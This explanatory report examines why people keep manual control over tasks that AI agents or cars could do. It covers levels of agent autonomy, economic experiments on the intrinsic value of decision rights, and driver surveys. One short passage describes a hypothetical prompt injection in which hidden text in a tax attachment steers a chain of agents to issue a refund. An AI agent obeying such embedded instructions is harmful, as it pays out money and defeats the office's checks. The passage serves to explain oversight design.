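# Who insists on keeping manual control, and what it means for rules on AI agents

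## What does it mean to keep manual control?

A person keeps manual control when she does a task or makes a decision that a machine could handle for her. The alternative is to delegate it to a machine or another person. Many people decline to delegate even when the machine would do the job at least as well as they would. Drivers and pilots have long faced this choice, and anybody with a phone now faces it too, because software has started to do errands for people.

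Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's evening flight to Rome. An AI agent on her phone finds a seat for the next morning for 40 euros more, and offers to rebook her, cancel the first night at the hotel and claim the refund. She can have it ask before each step. She can let it go ahead while she watches the screen, ready to stop it. Or she can put the phone away and read the result later.

In November 2026, four companies, including Mastercard, announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user first approved the exact booking and price, and a mismatch between that approval and the transaction would have stopped the payment. This was a demonstration, with no date for a public launch. Glenn Fogel, who runs the travel company Booking Holdings, envisions a single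 "yes" that sets off the rebooking, the refund and the rental car together (Fortune, 2026). United Airlines, however, has banned AI agents from booking for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026).

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps for a user, such as booking, buying or editing files. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that no definition is generally accepted, but two features matter for control. First, the agent chooses its own steps. In the definition of *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a language model decides during the work which actions to take, how many and in what order, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. A user who approves a task at the outset therefore doesn't know exactly what she is agreeing to. Second, the agent carries out the steps itself.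 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts it with an assistant, which helps a human make a decision that the human then carries out. An agent takes the human's place within a set scope, while the human defines that scope and deals with exceptions.

### The steps between manual control and full automation

Engineers have long used levels to describe how work is divided between a person and a machine, from fully manual to fully automated. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea work, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user.

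Two older terms overlap with these levels. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. The table applies these levels and terms to the cancelled flight, with full manual control added at the top.

| Role of the traveller | What happens | Where she stands |
|---|---|---|
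| No agent | She searches, compares and phones the airline herself | Full manual control |
| Operator | She runs the search; the agent suggests flights and fills in forms when she asks | In the loop |
| Collaborator | She picks the flight while the agent deals with the hotel; she can take over its part at any time | In the loop for her part, on the loop for the agent's |
| Consultant | The agent plans and leads, asks whether she minds an early start, and revises on request | In the loop when it consults her, otherwise on the loop |
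| Approver | The agent does the work and stops only for a password, a large payment or a problem it cannot solve | In the loop for those moments, otherwise on the loop |
| Observer | The agent does everything; she can read its log and switch it off | On the loop while she watches, out of the loop once she stops |

Commercial products offer a coarser version of the same choice. Anthropic gives users of its browser agent three settings. In the first, the agent asks for approval before each action. In the second, it screens its own actions for safety and asks only when needed. In the third, it neither asks nor checks. Software does the routine checking in the second setting, though it is easy to mistake this for human supervision. OpenAI also divides permissions by type of action, so a user can let ChatGPT read from a connected app without asking.

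Feng and colleagues take one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and request, through all five levels of their scale to show that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow from capability. A very able agent can still ask permission at every turn. Improving agents will therefore not by itself determine how much control the traveller keeps. The developer, the user or a legislator has to decide that.

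The scale describes a user's formal powers, not how much attention she pays. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve requests without considering them. A traveller who taps "allow" eight times without reading is in the loop, but she probably has less real control than one who is not in the loop but watches closely, ready to press stop.

### Seven reasons for keeping control

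The most obvious reason the traveller might insist on approving every step is that she expects a better result. She may prefer losing a night in Rome to changing planes in Frankfurt, and the agent may not have that information. She may also fear that somebody will trick the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical tax office where a citizen's attachment contains instructions, invisible to people but readable by the model, to issue a refund and close the file. One agent summarises the attachment, a second drafts the closure, and a third can issue payments. A clerk in that office would have good reason to check each payment.

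Control has instrumental value when a person wants it for the sake of results, even if the person is wrong about the results. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms humans. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human's judgement over that of an algorithm that performs better. Some of this aversion may come from misjudging which performs better, and evidence should correct that mistake.

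Distrust of the provider is also instrumental, but proof of competence won't remove it. Wheeler and colleagues observe that an agent can be competent and still serve the commercial goals of the company behind it. If the traveller suspects that the agent favours airlines that pay a commission, a record of flawless bookings doesn't show her that it chose those flights in her interest.

Legal liability gives her a third instrumental reason. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a user delegates authority to an AI agent much as a landlord does to an estate agent, but that the legal system developed around human operators and has not yet settled who is responsible for what the software does. Someone who may have to pay for a mistaken, non-refundable ticket will want to see it before the agent buys it. Liability can also give a person a reason to give up control, if they expect the provider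 to be held responsible.

Keeping a skill is harder to classify, but it belongs with the instrumental reasons because the benefit of practice mostly comes later, when the person does the task better or has to cope with the machine failing. Feng and colleagues instead list it among cases where doing a task oneself has "intrinsic value", with the example of practising a language rather than letting AI translate. Keeping a skill matters more to a pilot than to someone rebooking a holiday.

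The remaining three reasons are enjoyment, identity and the value of the choice itself. Some people like planning trips. Others think of themselves as seasoned travellers and would feel slightly diminished if software made the arrangements. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) suggests a similar mechanism, in which holding on to a decision supports a person's sense of her own competence. Someone may also simply want to be the one who decides, even if she doesn't enjoy the task and her self-image isn't at stake. This is the intrinsic value of control, the value a person puts on deciding when it does not change the expected result.

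All three, along with plain habit, are forms of attachment to control, which means wanting to keep more control than the expected results justify. Calling this attachment does not imply that it is irrational. A man who drives a mountain road for fun loses that enjoyment when the car takes over, even if he arrives at the same time and in the same condition.

One way to tell whether someone wants manual control for instrumental reasons or out of attachment is to imagine that the instrumental reasons no longer apply. For a traveller using a booking agent, this would mean that the agent books exactly what she would have booked and serves no company's commercial interests, the provider carries all liability, and she has no skill to lose. If she still wants to press the button herself, her reason is attachment.

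### Control by oneself and control by another human

The discussion so far has been about personal control, in which the person affected by a decision also makes it. A driver who refuses to let the car steer wants personal control. An airline passenger can't have it, because nobody will let her fly the aircraft, but she can want control by another human, a pilot who decides on behalf of everyone aboard. Patients are often more like the passenger than the driver, because a doctor makes many of the decisions for them.

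It is easy to confuse wanting to keep control yourself with wanting some human to be in control. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), an announcement for a university conference on keeping humans in charge, quotes the bioengineer Russ Altman, who would rather have a doctor supported by AI, or a driver whose car helps him stay safe, than a machine that does the whole job. The driver keeps control over his own journey, but the doctor makes decisions about somebody else's body, which the patient had already delegated before any AI was involved. The phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify which human.

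A passenger who wants a human pilot will not fly the plane or make any of the choices, so she cannot want one because she enjoys flying, wants to keep up a skill or values making the choice herself. She may expect a pilot to bring better results, or distrust the airline's reasons for removing one. If neither explains her wish, the remaining explanations are habit and a preference for having a human decide for its own sake, which is different from wanting to decide herself.

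The two wishes can even conflict. In one version of their experiment, Freundt and colleagues found that people would pay, on average, only about half as much to keep a decision when the alternative was a coin toss as when it was another participant. At least in that setting, people seem to have minded another person deciding for them more than they minded a coin toss. A coin is not an AI agent, so the result is only weak evidence about software that reasons. But it suggests that someone who wants to decide for herself may not accept a human substitute as second best.

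### Surveys, observed use and willingness to pay

A complaint from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell why someone objects to an automated decision. American Airlines has software that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and rebooks them in advance, and the airline says average delays to the final destination have fallen 25 percent since 2023. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) describes how the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen publicly objected that the airline had changed his itinerary without asking. His objection suggests that he values the choice itself, but he may instead have minded getting a worse result, or may well have minded both, because his original connecting flight was also running late and the software may have been wrong that he would miss it.

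Surveys, which collect stated preferences (what people say they would choose), have this problem on a large scale. In a Booking.com survey of more than 37,000 people, summarised in Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026), only 12 percent were comfortable with AI making decisions on its own. Any of the seven reasons could explain a respondent's discomfort. One may worry about a wrong booking, another about a hidden commission, and a third may like choosing hotels. Booking.com's *The Global AI Sentiment Report* (2025) reports that even the keenest groups of users refuse to remove all human involvement from decisions. That finding doesn't show whether they want to be involved themselves or want somebody to be.

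More specific questions help somewhat. Realtid also cites a survey of 3,250 travellers in which 63 percent wanted AI to watch hotel prices but only 44 percent were comfortable with it planning their route. People may enjoy planning, or they may think a machine is better at comparing prices than at matching their taste, which would be an instrumental reason. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about trust, savings and personal fulfilment, as well as their wish to automate. People who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation, and people who feared losing fulfilment wanted less. This is decent evidence that both kinds of reason matter, but it doesn't show how much of one person's reluctance comes from each, because someone who loves planning trips may rate the agent as less trustworthy for that reason.

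A researcher could instead ask people to imagine an agent proven to be as good as they are, but respondents may not believe the premise. Someone who answers "I'd still rather do it myself" may be attached to doing the task, or may doubt the proof without saying so.

Observed use avoids one weakness, since people bear the consequences of what they do. Economists call such a choice a revealed preference, but it doesn't show the motive, and it depends on the available options. United's customers book by hand partly because United forbids the alternative. Default settings also matter. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, advises users to start with the mode that asks for approval, and they have to turn on the freer modes in the settings before they can select them. A count of users who approve actions by hand would therefore include both people who prefer to do so and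 people who never changed the settings.

The third method puts a price on the choice. Freundt and colleagues split the gain from deciding for oneself into two parts, which in simplified form are

gain from keeping the choice = *B* + *d*

where *B* is the instrumental benefit and *d* the intrinsic value. *B* equals the value of the option the person would pick, minus the average value of what the delegate might pick, weighted by how likely she thinks each pick is. Say the traveller values a direct flight at 100 euros and a flight with a stop at 60, and believes the agent would choose the direct one nine times in ten. Delegating is then worth 96 euros to her on average, and *B* is 4. If she turns down a 10-euro discount for letting the agent choose, those 10 euros are her control premium, the money she gives up to keep the decision. Expected results account for 4 of them. At least 6 must come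 from attachment, provided that nothing else, such as liability, differs between the two routes.

An outside observer sees the refused discount but not the person's values or her beliefs about the agent. Because both vary from person to person, Freundt and colleagues consider it infeasible, as far as they know, to isolate the intrinsic part from surveys or everyday behaviour. Instead, they find two options that a person values equally, so that *B* is zero whichever one the delegate picks, and then measure what she will pay to choose between them. These payments had no significant relation to any of five established questionnaire measures of autonomy and control. The method is precise but artificial, because the options were lotteries for small sums. The researchers caution that the value people place on choosing may depend heavily on what they are choosing.

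## Do people value control for its own sake?

On average, people do value control for its own sake, though not by much, and a sizeable minority would rather someone else decided. Economists have tested this by letting people give up real money to keep a decision, in experiments where the researchers could calculate or cancel out what the decision was worth in earnings. Most of the average control premiums they found were between about 5 and 17 percent of the value at stake. The evidence comes largely from quizzes and lotteries for small sums, so it shows that the preference exists much more reliably than it shows how strong the preference is in a car or on a booking site.

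### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to choose between two bets. One paid if the participant answered a quiz question correctly, and the other paid if her partner answered a different question correctly. People might bet on themselves too often because they overrate themselves, so the researchers also asked how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of her expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

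Both bets paid the same 20 dollars, so a cautious person and a gambler should both choose whichever they think is more likely to pay. A taste for risk therefore can't explain why someone would bet on herself when she thinks she has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and her partner has a 60 percent chance.

The headline gap, however, probably compares one group's choices with another group's beliefs. In Owens and colleagues' 2012 draft, the 64.9 percent comes from a separate group of 22 people who chose between bets without stating any probabilities, and the published figure likely has the same origin. Among participants who did both, the gap was much smaller. They bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time, while their stated probabilities predicted 56.3 percent. With accurate beliefs and no interest in control, they would have bet on themselves half the time. So overconfidence explains roughly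 two thirds of the excess over half, and the control premium about one third.

Owens and colleagues suspect that the smaller gap is an underestimate, because participants could see their own two probabilities when they chose and may have felt silly taking the worse bet. That's plausible, but the 22 may simply have been more overconfident, and nobody asked them why they chose as they did.

The participants' preference for control also depended on how much it lowered their chance of winning. When the two probabilities were within ten points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, 12 points more than expected from their beliefs. When the difference exceeded 20 points, nearly everyone took the better bet. Of the 83 people who had at least one chance to keep control by accepting worse odds, 26 did so at least once.

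This matters for the range of 8 to 15 percent, which reflects two ways of filling a gap in the data. Suppose a participant backs herself when the chances are equal and backs her partner when he is 20 points more likely to succeed. Her limit lies somewhere in between. The higher estimate puts it at the midpoint, so she counts as willing to give up ten points, though she never gave up any. The lower estimate puts it at zero. By the lower estimate, 18 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a consistent limit would accept a lower chance of success to keep control, 6 would accept one to avoid control, and 45 would do neither. The lower figure seems safer to quote.

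Researchers usually reward honest beliefs with a scheme in which stating a higher probability makes a participant's pay more likely to depend on her own answer and less likely to depend on a random draw. Someone who likes to depend on herself therefore has a reason to exaggerate. According to *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, people state beliefs about themselves that are 18 percent higher than their true ones for this reason, and non-monetary motives account for at least 68 percent of what would normally be counted as overconfidence. Owens and colleagues used a scheme of this kind and acknowledged the problem. Some of the overconfidence they subtracted may have been a wish for control, so they may have underestimated how much people value it.

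Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) followed the same protocol with a different task and again found that people preferred, on average, to rely on their own solution, so the basic result doesn't depend on one set of quiz questions. In the original experiment, however, participants took the quiz whichever bet they chose. They were choosing whose performance would count, not whether to hand over the task, and pride in their own performance could explain that choice just as well as a wish to decide could.

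### Putting a price on a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz tested something closer to actual delegation in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013; published in a journal in 2014), and several later teams borrowed their method. In each round, one player starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to a second player, the delegate.

1. The owner of the right picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is the project's percentage chance of success, and higher effort costs more. The delegate separately makes the same two choices.
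2. Without seeing the delegate's effort, the owner names the lowest effort at which she would hand over the decision. If the delegate's effort reaches that minimum, his choices take effect and he bears the cost. Otherwise hers do.
3. Her answers define two lotteries. The control lottery contains her possible payoffs if she keeps the decision. The delegation lottery contains her possible payoffs if the delegate supplies exactly the minimum effort and picks the project he prefers. She has named the point at which she is just willing to let go, so keeping the decision and handing it over should be worth the same to her.
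4. Later, the researchers show her both lotteries again, shuffled among others, without mentioning delegation or telling her where they came from. For each she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure sum she would accept instead of playing.

If she cared only about results, she would put the same price on the two lotteries. If she also values holding the right, she will have demanded a better lottery before giving it up, and the difference shows when she prices the lotteries on their own:

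intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

This example uses the payoffs from one of their games and an invented player. She gets 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the delegate's succeeds, and 100 if the chosen project fails. If she keeps the decision and chooses an effort of 60, 36 points are deducted whatever the outcome, so she has a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, or 136 on average. If she hands the decision over and the delegate's effort is 40, she has a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100, which also averages 136.

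But she insists on an effort of at least 55. She would turn down a delegate who offered 50, even though he would bring her 145 points on average and keeping control would bring her 136. Her attitude to risk might explain this, so the fourth step is necessary. Suppose she later values the control lottery at 120 points and the delegation lottery at 140. The intrinsic value of the decision is then 20 points, or 16.7 percent of the control lottery's value. Both valuations already reflect her dislike of risk, so it can't explain the difference.

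The invented player's 16.7 percent matches the average that Bartling and colleagues found among 69 owners in Zurich. About 83 percent of the owners valued the right positively and 16 percent valued it negatively. The average depends on people pricing lotteries sensibly. Comparing only the two lotteries' expected earnings skips the fourth step but ignores attitudes to risk. That comparison gives a gap of 7.1 percent, so the preference remains but is less than half as large.

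Bartling and colleagues also tested whether people valued the right simply because they hated parting with something they already had, or because they believed that personal involvement brought luck. People who were especially averse to losses did not value the right more, which counts against the first explanation. Participants did not seem to believe the second either, since 91 percent would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own earnings. Rolling dice is a form of manual control, and few people would pay for it when there was nothing to decide.

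Surprisingly, Bartling and colleagues found that people placed more intrinsic value on making a decision themselves when their interests were closely aligned with the delegate's than when they diverged, even though diverging interests gave them more instrumental reason to keep control. Bartling and colleagues suggest that deciding feels more comfortable when it doesn't hurt the other person. Whatever the reason, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these people enjoyed getting their way at someone else's expense.

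Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. In their 2020 draft, the average for individuals in Cologne was 17.0 percent, almost exactly the original figure. Experimental effects often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment, so this is strong support for the finding, at least among people who take part in laboratory experiments at German-speaking universities.

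In the same study, pairs of people also held the right jointly. Pairs who worked together smoothly valued it at 8.6 percent, while pairs in which somebody felt excluded or gave up valued it at 38.7 percent. There were only nine pairs in the second group and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, the difference is a hint that the premium depends on circumstances and isn't just a fixed trait.

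### Paying to choose, and paying not to

The owner in these games picks a project, sets the effort and affects another person's pay all at once. Freundt and colleagues avoided this by using only a choice between two equally valued options.

Finding those two options was the first step. Each participant made ten choices between a fixed lottery and one whose top prize changed from round to round. The fixed lottery paid 1,600 points with a 75 percent chance and 600 points otherwise. The other paid its top prize or 600 points with equal chances. If a participant took the changing lottery when its top prize was 2,300 but refused it at 2,200, her point of indifference lay between those two prizes, and the software narrowed it down further. It also inserted a few checks for consistency.

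In the second step, she made ten more decisions involving the two lotteries she valued equally. Each was between "I choose" at a stated price and "I delegate" for free. Sometimes the price was negative, so she would receive a bonus for choosing. The delegate was another participant, who received a fixed fee and gained nothing from either lottery. Someone who cares only about results should refuse to pay anything to choose and accept any bonus for choosing.

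Of 1,422 people recruited online, 53.8 percent were willing to pay to choose, 19.1 percent were indifferent and 27.1 percent were willing to pay not to choose. On average, people would pay 5 percent of the lottery's expected value to choose, but this figure combines opposite preferences. Those who wanted to choose would pay 14 percent on average, while those who preferred not to choose would pay 9 percent to avoid it.

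The 743 participants who kept the choice split almost evenly between the two lotteries, 49.3 percent to 50.7 percent. This supports the method's estimates of which lotteries people were indifferent between. If those estimates had been wrong, one would expect these participants to lean towards the lottery with the more tempting prize.

More than a quarter of the sample paid to avoid choosing, though an average makes them easy to overlook. Their motives are unclear. Some may dislike picking between things they can't rank, and some may like leaving the outcome to chance. Freundt and colleagues point out that the share resembles the 29 percent in an earlier experiment who paid to have a random device choose for them. Some of the majority may have paid to choose because they dislike randomness, and a stranger's decision is as unpredictable to them as a random draw. The experiment can't fully separate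 that motive from a love of autonomy.

Men were willing to pay more than women on average to keep control, and so were people who described themselves as willing to take risks. If people valued control only for the outcomes it brings, cautious people should have been willing to pay more instead, because delegating adds a little uncertainty, if anything. Other personal characteristics, including how much people trusted others, explained little.

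Five established questionnaire measures also failed to predict how much people would pay for control. Most of them measure how much control people feel they have, rather than how much they want. The desirability-of-control scale does cover the wish to make one's own decisions and to avoid situations where others are in charge, but its relation to what people would pay was weak and not statistically significant. People who say in a survey that they like to be in control may be right about themselves in general, but their answers are a poor guide to what they will give up to control a particular decision.

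Freundt and colleagues' average is well below the 16.7 percent from Zurich. They attribute the difference to a cleaner measurement, with less uncertainty about the delegate and fewer leftover benefits from choosing. That probably explains part of it. People may also value picking between two equivalent lotteries less than choosing a project, deciding how hard to work on it and seeing it through.

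### Do people mind machines, or anybody else deciding?

Someone who won't let software decide may dislike software, or may dislike letting anyone else decide. Evidence about delegation to people can't tell us which explanation is right, and experiments with machines have had somewhat different results.

In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, a coin toss halved payments from 67 points to 33, which suggests that people dislike having others decide. Among the participants with the most consistent choices, the average fell to 15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some participants may also have felt that deciding to toss the coin was a way of choosing, since a coin has no will of its own.

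*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) used the Zurich method in France and Japan and reached a different answer. It compared three kinds of delegate: a person, a computer program, and a program deciding for a passive person who received the earnings. If people keep decisions to be independent of others, the premium should drop when a program replaces the human delegate. If they want power over others, the premium should be higher when their choices affect a passive person's earnings than when they face only a program.

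Neither motive was significant in either country. The only significant motive was what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. Since that wish is about oneself, it is just as strong when the alternative is a machine rather than another person.

The two findings may be compatible. A player in the Zurich game has already chosen a project and an effort level, and delegating means discarding that plan. A participant choosing between two equally good lotteries has no plan to lose, so her feelings about the delegate may count for more. Ferreira and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why another team, using a different design, did find a desire for independence. They suggest that wanting to carry out a decision one has already made may crowd out that desire. If that is right, we should expect people to resist delegating to a machine most when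 they have already worked out what they want to do.

These machines were very simple, however. A coin flip uses no information about the decision, and the players knew that the program in France and Japan set its effort at random. Refusing to hand a decision to a random number generator is quite different from refusing to hand it to a system that is good at the task.

Research on algorithm aversion starts with systems that are good at the task. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes, which seemed to show that people hold machines to a harsher standard than themselves. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

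If people rejected algorithms only because they worried about accuracy, being allowed a small adjustment shouldn't reassure them much, since it can't repair a bad forecast. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* treats the second finding as part of a broader preference for having a hand in the outcome, and links it to experiments by Owens and colleagues and by Bartling and colleagues. But people may instead want the adjustment because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is enough to catch the algorithm's worst mistakes. Under either explanation, many people who reject an algorithm outright seem to want some say in the result more than they want to do the whole task themselves.

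People who choose their own judgement over an algorithm may be averse to algorithms or attached to control, and comparing the algorithm with a human delegate helps separate the two. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let people delegate to a human or to an AI, and found that they delegated too little to both, but more to the AI. This is what one would expect if people are mainly reluctant to give up control at all. It also fits the coin result, in which another person was the less welcome substitute.

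"Algorithm aversion" is probably a misleading name for much of the reluctance it describes, because someone who won't hand her forecast to software may be at least as unwilling to hand it to a colleague. Some people do distrust machines in particular, and seeing them make errors increases that distrust.

### Beyond quizzes and lotteries

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Freundt and colleagues' online study, the average price of keeping the choice was less than seven pence. People will indulge many preferences at that price, and this one may disappear when larger sums are involved.

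The available evidence suggests that the value people place on control depends on the stakes, so it is not just a small fixed fee for the pleasure of deciding. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the intrinsic value roughly doubled too. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with Swiss students at considerably higher stakes, and the average payment in points was not significantly different, although the median student would pay nothing. At Cornell, Korting found average control premiums of 9 to 32 percent above the instrumental value of the decision, and these also varied with the stakes.

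But even the higher stakes in a laboratory are only tens of francs. If 5 percent carried over to a 300-euro flight, the traveller from the cancelled trip to Rome would pay 15 euros to choose between two flights she likes equally. Some people might, but that seems a lot for an average. No experiment described here comes close to testing it, let alone the equivalent for a house or an operation.

Part of the premium may come from people overestimating how useful control will be, which is an instrumental motive rather than an intrinsic one. In Korting's research, which bears on schemes that let an electricity company turn down its customers' appliances remotely, the reasons participants gave were consistent with overvaluing the ability to keep their options open. Freundt and colleagues' design is the least exposed to this problem, because the options were equally good and control over the choice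 had no practical use. It also produced the lowest average premium for a human delegate. Around 5 percent is therefore the best estimate of the purely intrinsic part, and the larger figures probably include other things.

Overconfidence is harder to separate from the wish for control outside the laboratory. Owens and colleagues could ask people for their beliefs about each quiz question and subtract the effect of overconfidence. Nobody can do that for a driver who refuses to switch on the automation, or for a manager who rewrites everything her assistant drafts. Overconfidence did more than the wish for control to make people rely on themselves in the quiz, and there is no obvious reason to expect its relative influence to be smaller elsewhere. Reluctance to delegate in daily life is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that people value control for its own sake.

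Lotteries also leave out much of what people might be attached to. Nobody has a habit of choosing between a 50 percent chance of 2,300 points and a 75 percent chance of 1,600, or sees doing it well as part of who they are. Driving can involve enjoyment, habit and identity, so people could be far more attached to it than to choosing lotteries. On the other hand, choosing a lottery takes seconds, while comparing flights can take an evening. Someone who would give up 5 percent to make an effortless choice themselves might happily pay to avoid a tedious one. The experiments don't show which of these effects is larger, and the answer surely differs between tasks such as driving on a mountain road and getting a hotel refund.

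AI agents also differ from these studies in the number of decisions involved. Participants knew that only one or a few of their choices would count, whereas an agent that asks permission at every step may give its user dozens of small choices in an afternoon. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may work like an ordinary consumption good, so that each additional choice is worth less to somebody who already has plenty. If so, the traveller might pay both to pick her own flight and to avoid being asked about the airport bus.

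## Do drivers want to keep driving?

Most American drivers say they want to keep driving, and that share has barely changed since 2018, even though driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Their most common reason is safety, so their answers don't necessarily show attachment to control.

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran surveys on this question from 2014 to 2016, when hardly anybody had ridden in a driverless car. In *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Schoettle and Sivak (2016) asked 618 licensed drivers how much self-driving they wanted in their own car. About 46 percent chose none, 39 percent chose a partially self-driving car that would need them only occasionally, and under 16 percent chose a completely self-driving one. Nineteen percent of men and 12 percent of women chose full self-driving, and people aged 60 or older were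 the least likely to choose it.

In the same survey, almost 95 percent of respondents said a completely self-driving car should still have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so that a driver could take over "if desired". The responses did not differ meaningfully by age or sex.

The wish to keep manual controls extends beyond people who reject self-driving technology. Of the whole sample, 15.5 percent preferred a completely self-driving car, but only 5.5 percent didn't want controls in one. Even if that 5.5 percent all preferred complete self-driving, nearly two thirds of the people with that preference still wanted controls.

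Some of the 95 percent who wanted a wheel are probably attached to control, but others may want it only for safety. The wheel cost nothing in the survey, and "if desired" covers an emergency stop as well as a drive for pleasure. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to put a price on the wheel, as the lottery experiments put a price on choosing. The 95 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of people attached to control, and probably far above the true share.

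### Ten years of surveys

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that three in four of the 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted to be able to take control manually if something went wrong. This doesn't show a fall from the Michigan survey's 95 percent, because the questions differed. The Michigan survey asked for a yes or no about taking over whenever one liked, while the newer one asked how far people agreed with a statement about things going wrong.

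Wording causes the same problem in other polls. In February 2026, 71 percent of Americans told Pew they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). An analysis described by KPBS (2026) used earlier data from the same Pew panel and found that just over 62 percent would not want to ride in one. These figures don't show that opinion has hardened, because people can feel uncomfortable about something and still want to try it. Polls also differ on how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10 percent in October 2025 and Pew found 5 percent four months later, although the share who have ever ridden in one should not fall.

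Surveys that repeat the same questions are a better guide. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and 2025. The motoring organisation AAA regularly asks drivers whether they would trust a self-driving car, and Kelley Blue Book and AAA Oregon/Idaho report some of the results. The market research company JD Power publishes an index of comfort with self-driving vehicles and willingness to buy one, most recently in *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps* (2026).

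| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather own a car they drive themselves (James) | 75% in 2018 | 73% in 2025 |
| Think roads are safest with all or mostly human drivers (James) | 47% in 2018 | 58% in 2025 |
| Would trust a self-driving car (Kelley Blue Book, AAA Oregon/Idaho) | 14% in 2021, 9% in 2024 | 13% in 2025 |
| Confidence index, out of 100 (JD Power (2023), JD Power) | 42 in 2021, 37 in 2023 | 39 in 2026 |

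Trust in self-driving cars fell and then partly recovered, while people's wish to drive themselves did not change. The only large change was in Gallup's polling, where the share of people who believe human drivers are safer rose by 11 points, too much to be sampling noise.

AAA's older figures need to be compared with more care. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported that three quarters of drivers were afraid and only 4 percent were unsure. By 2021, 54 percent were afraid and 14 percent trusted the cars, which leaves about a third in between. A change in the answer options is a likelier explanation than a sharp rise in the number of undecided drivers.

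AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), which used the same questions throughout, found that drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Over the same years, they became less comfortable with robotaxis and private driverless cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Passengers don't drive trains or taxis, so a wish for personal control can't explain why comfort with automated trains rose while comfort with robotaxis fell.

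### What drivers switch off

Many cars can warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, or steer the car back. In 2023, observers from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked the settings on 2,384 cars that came in for service around Washington, DC. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that 87 percent had the lane system on, compared with 51 percent in a similar study in 2016. The newer sample had many Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switch the system off, so the overall rise exaggerates the change. But use also rose within each of the three brands examined separately, Ford, Honda and Volvo. The driver's age and sex made no significant difference in 2023.

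In both studies, owners were more likely to leave the system on if it could steer as well as warn. We would expect the opposite from drivers who hate a machine touching the wheel. Ford owners were less receptive to steering help, with 42 percent choosing the warning alone and 35 percent having the steering help on.

Surveys in other countries find that more drivers switch these systems off. The consumer organisation Which? reports that 42 percent of car owners in Britain had disabled lane-keeping assistance. Its figure counts anyone who turns the system off at least sometimes, while the American observers recorded the setting on a single day, so the two are hard to compare. Half of those drivers found the system dangerous, annoying or distracting. In Australia, one in five drivers had turned off some safety feature, and WhichCar reports that 69 percent of them called the features annoying,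 distracting or too sensitive. Another 23 percent felt they didn't need the help, and 13 percent didn't trust it.

Some of drivers' annoyance may come from wanting to keep control. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* describes how lane-keeping can feel like the wheel tugging against the driver's hands, and someone who resents the tug may resent losing control as much as the false alarms. But Cox and colleagues found that drivers were 15 percent more likely to have the system on when they had to open a settings menu to turn it off, rather than press a button. If the resentment ran deep, such a small change in design wouldn't matter much, because drivers would open the menu.

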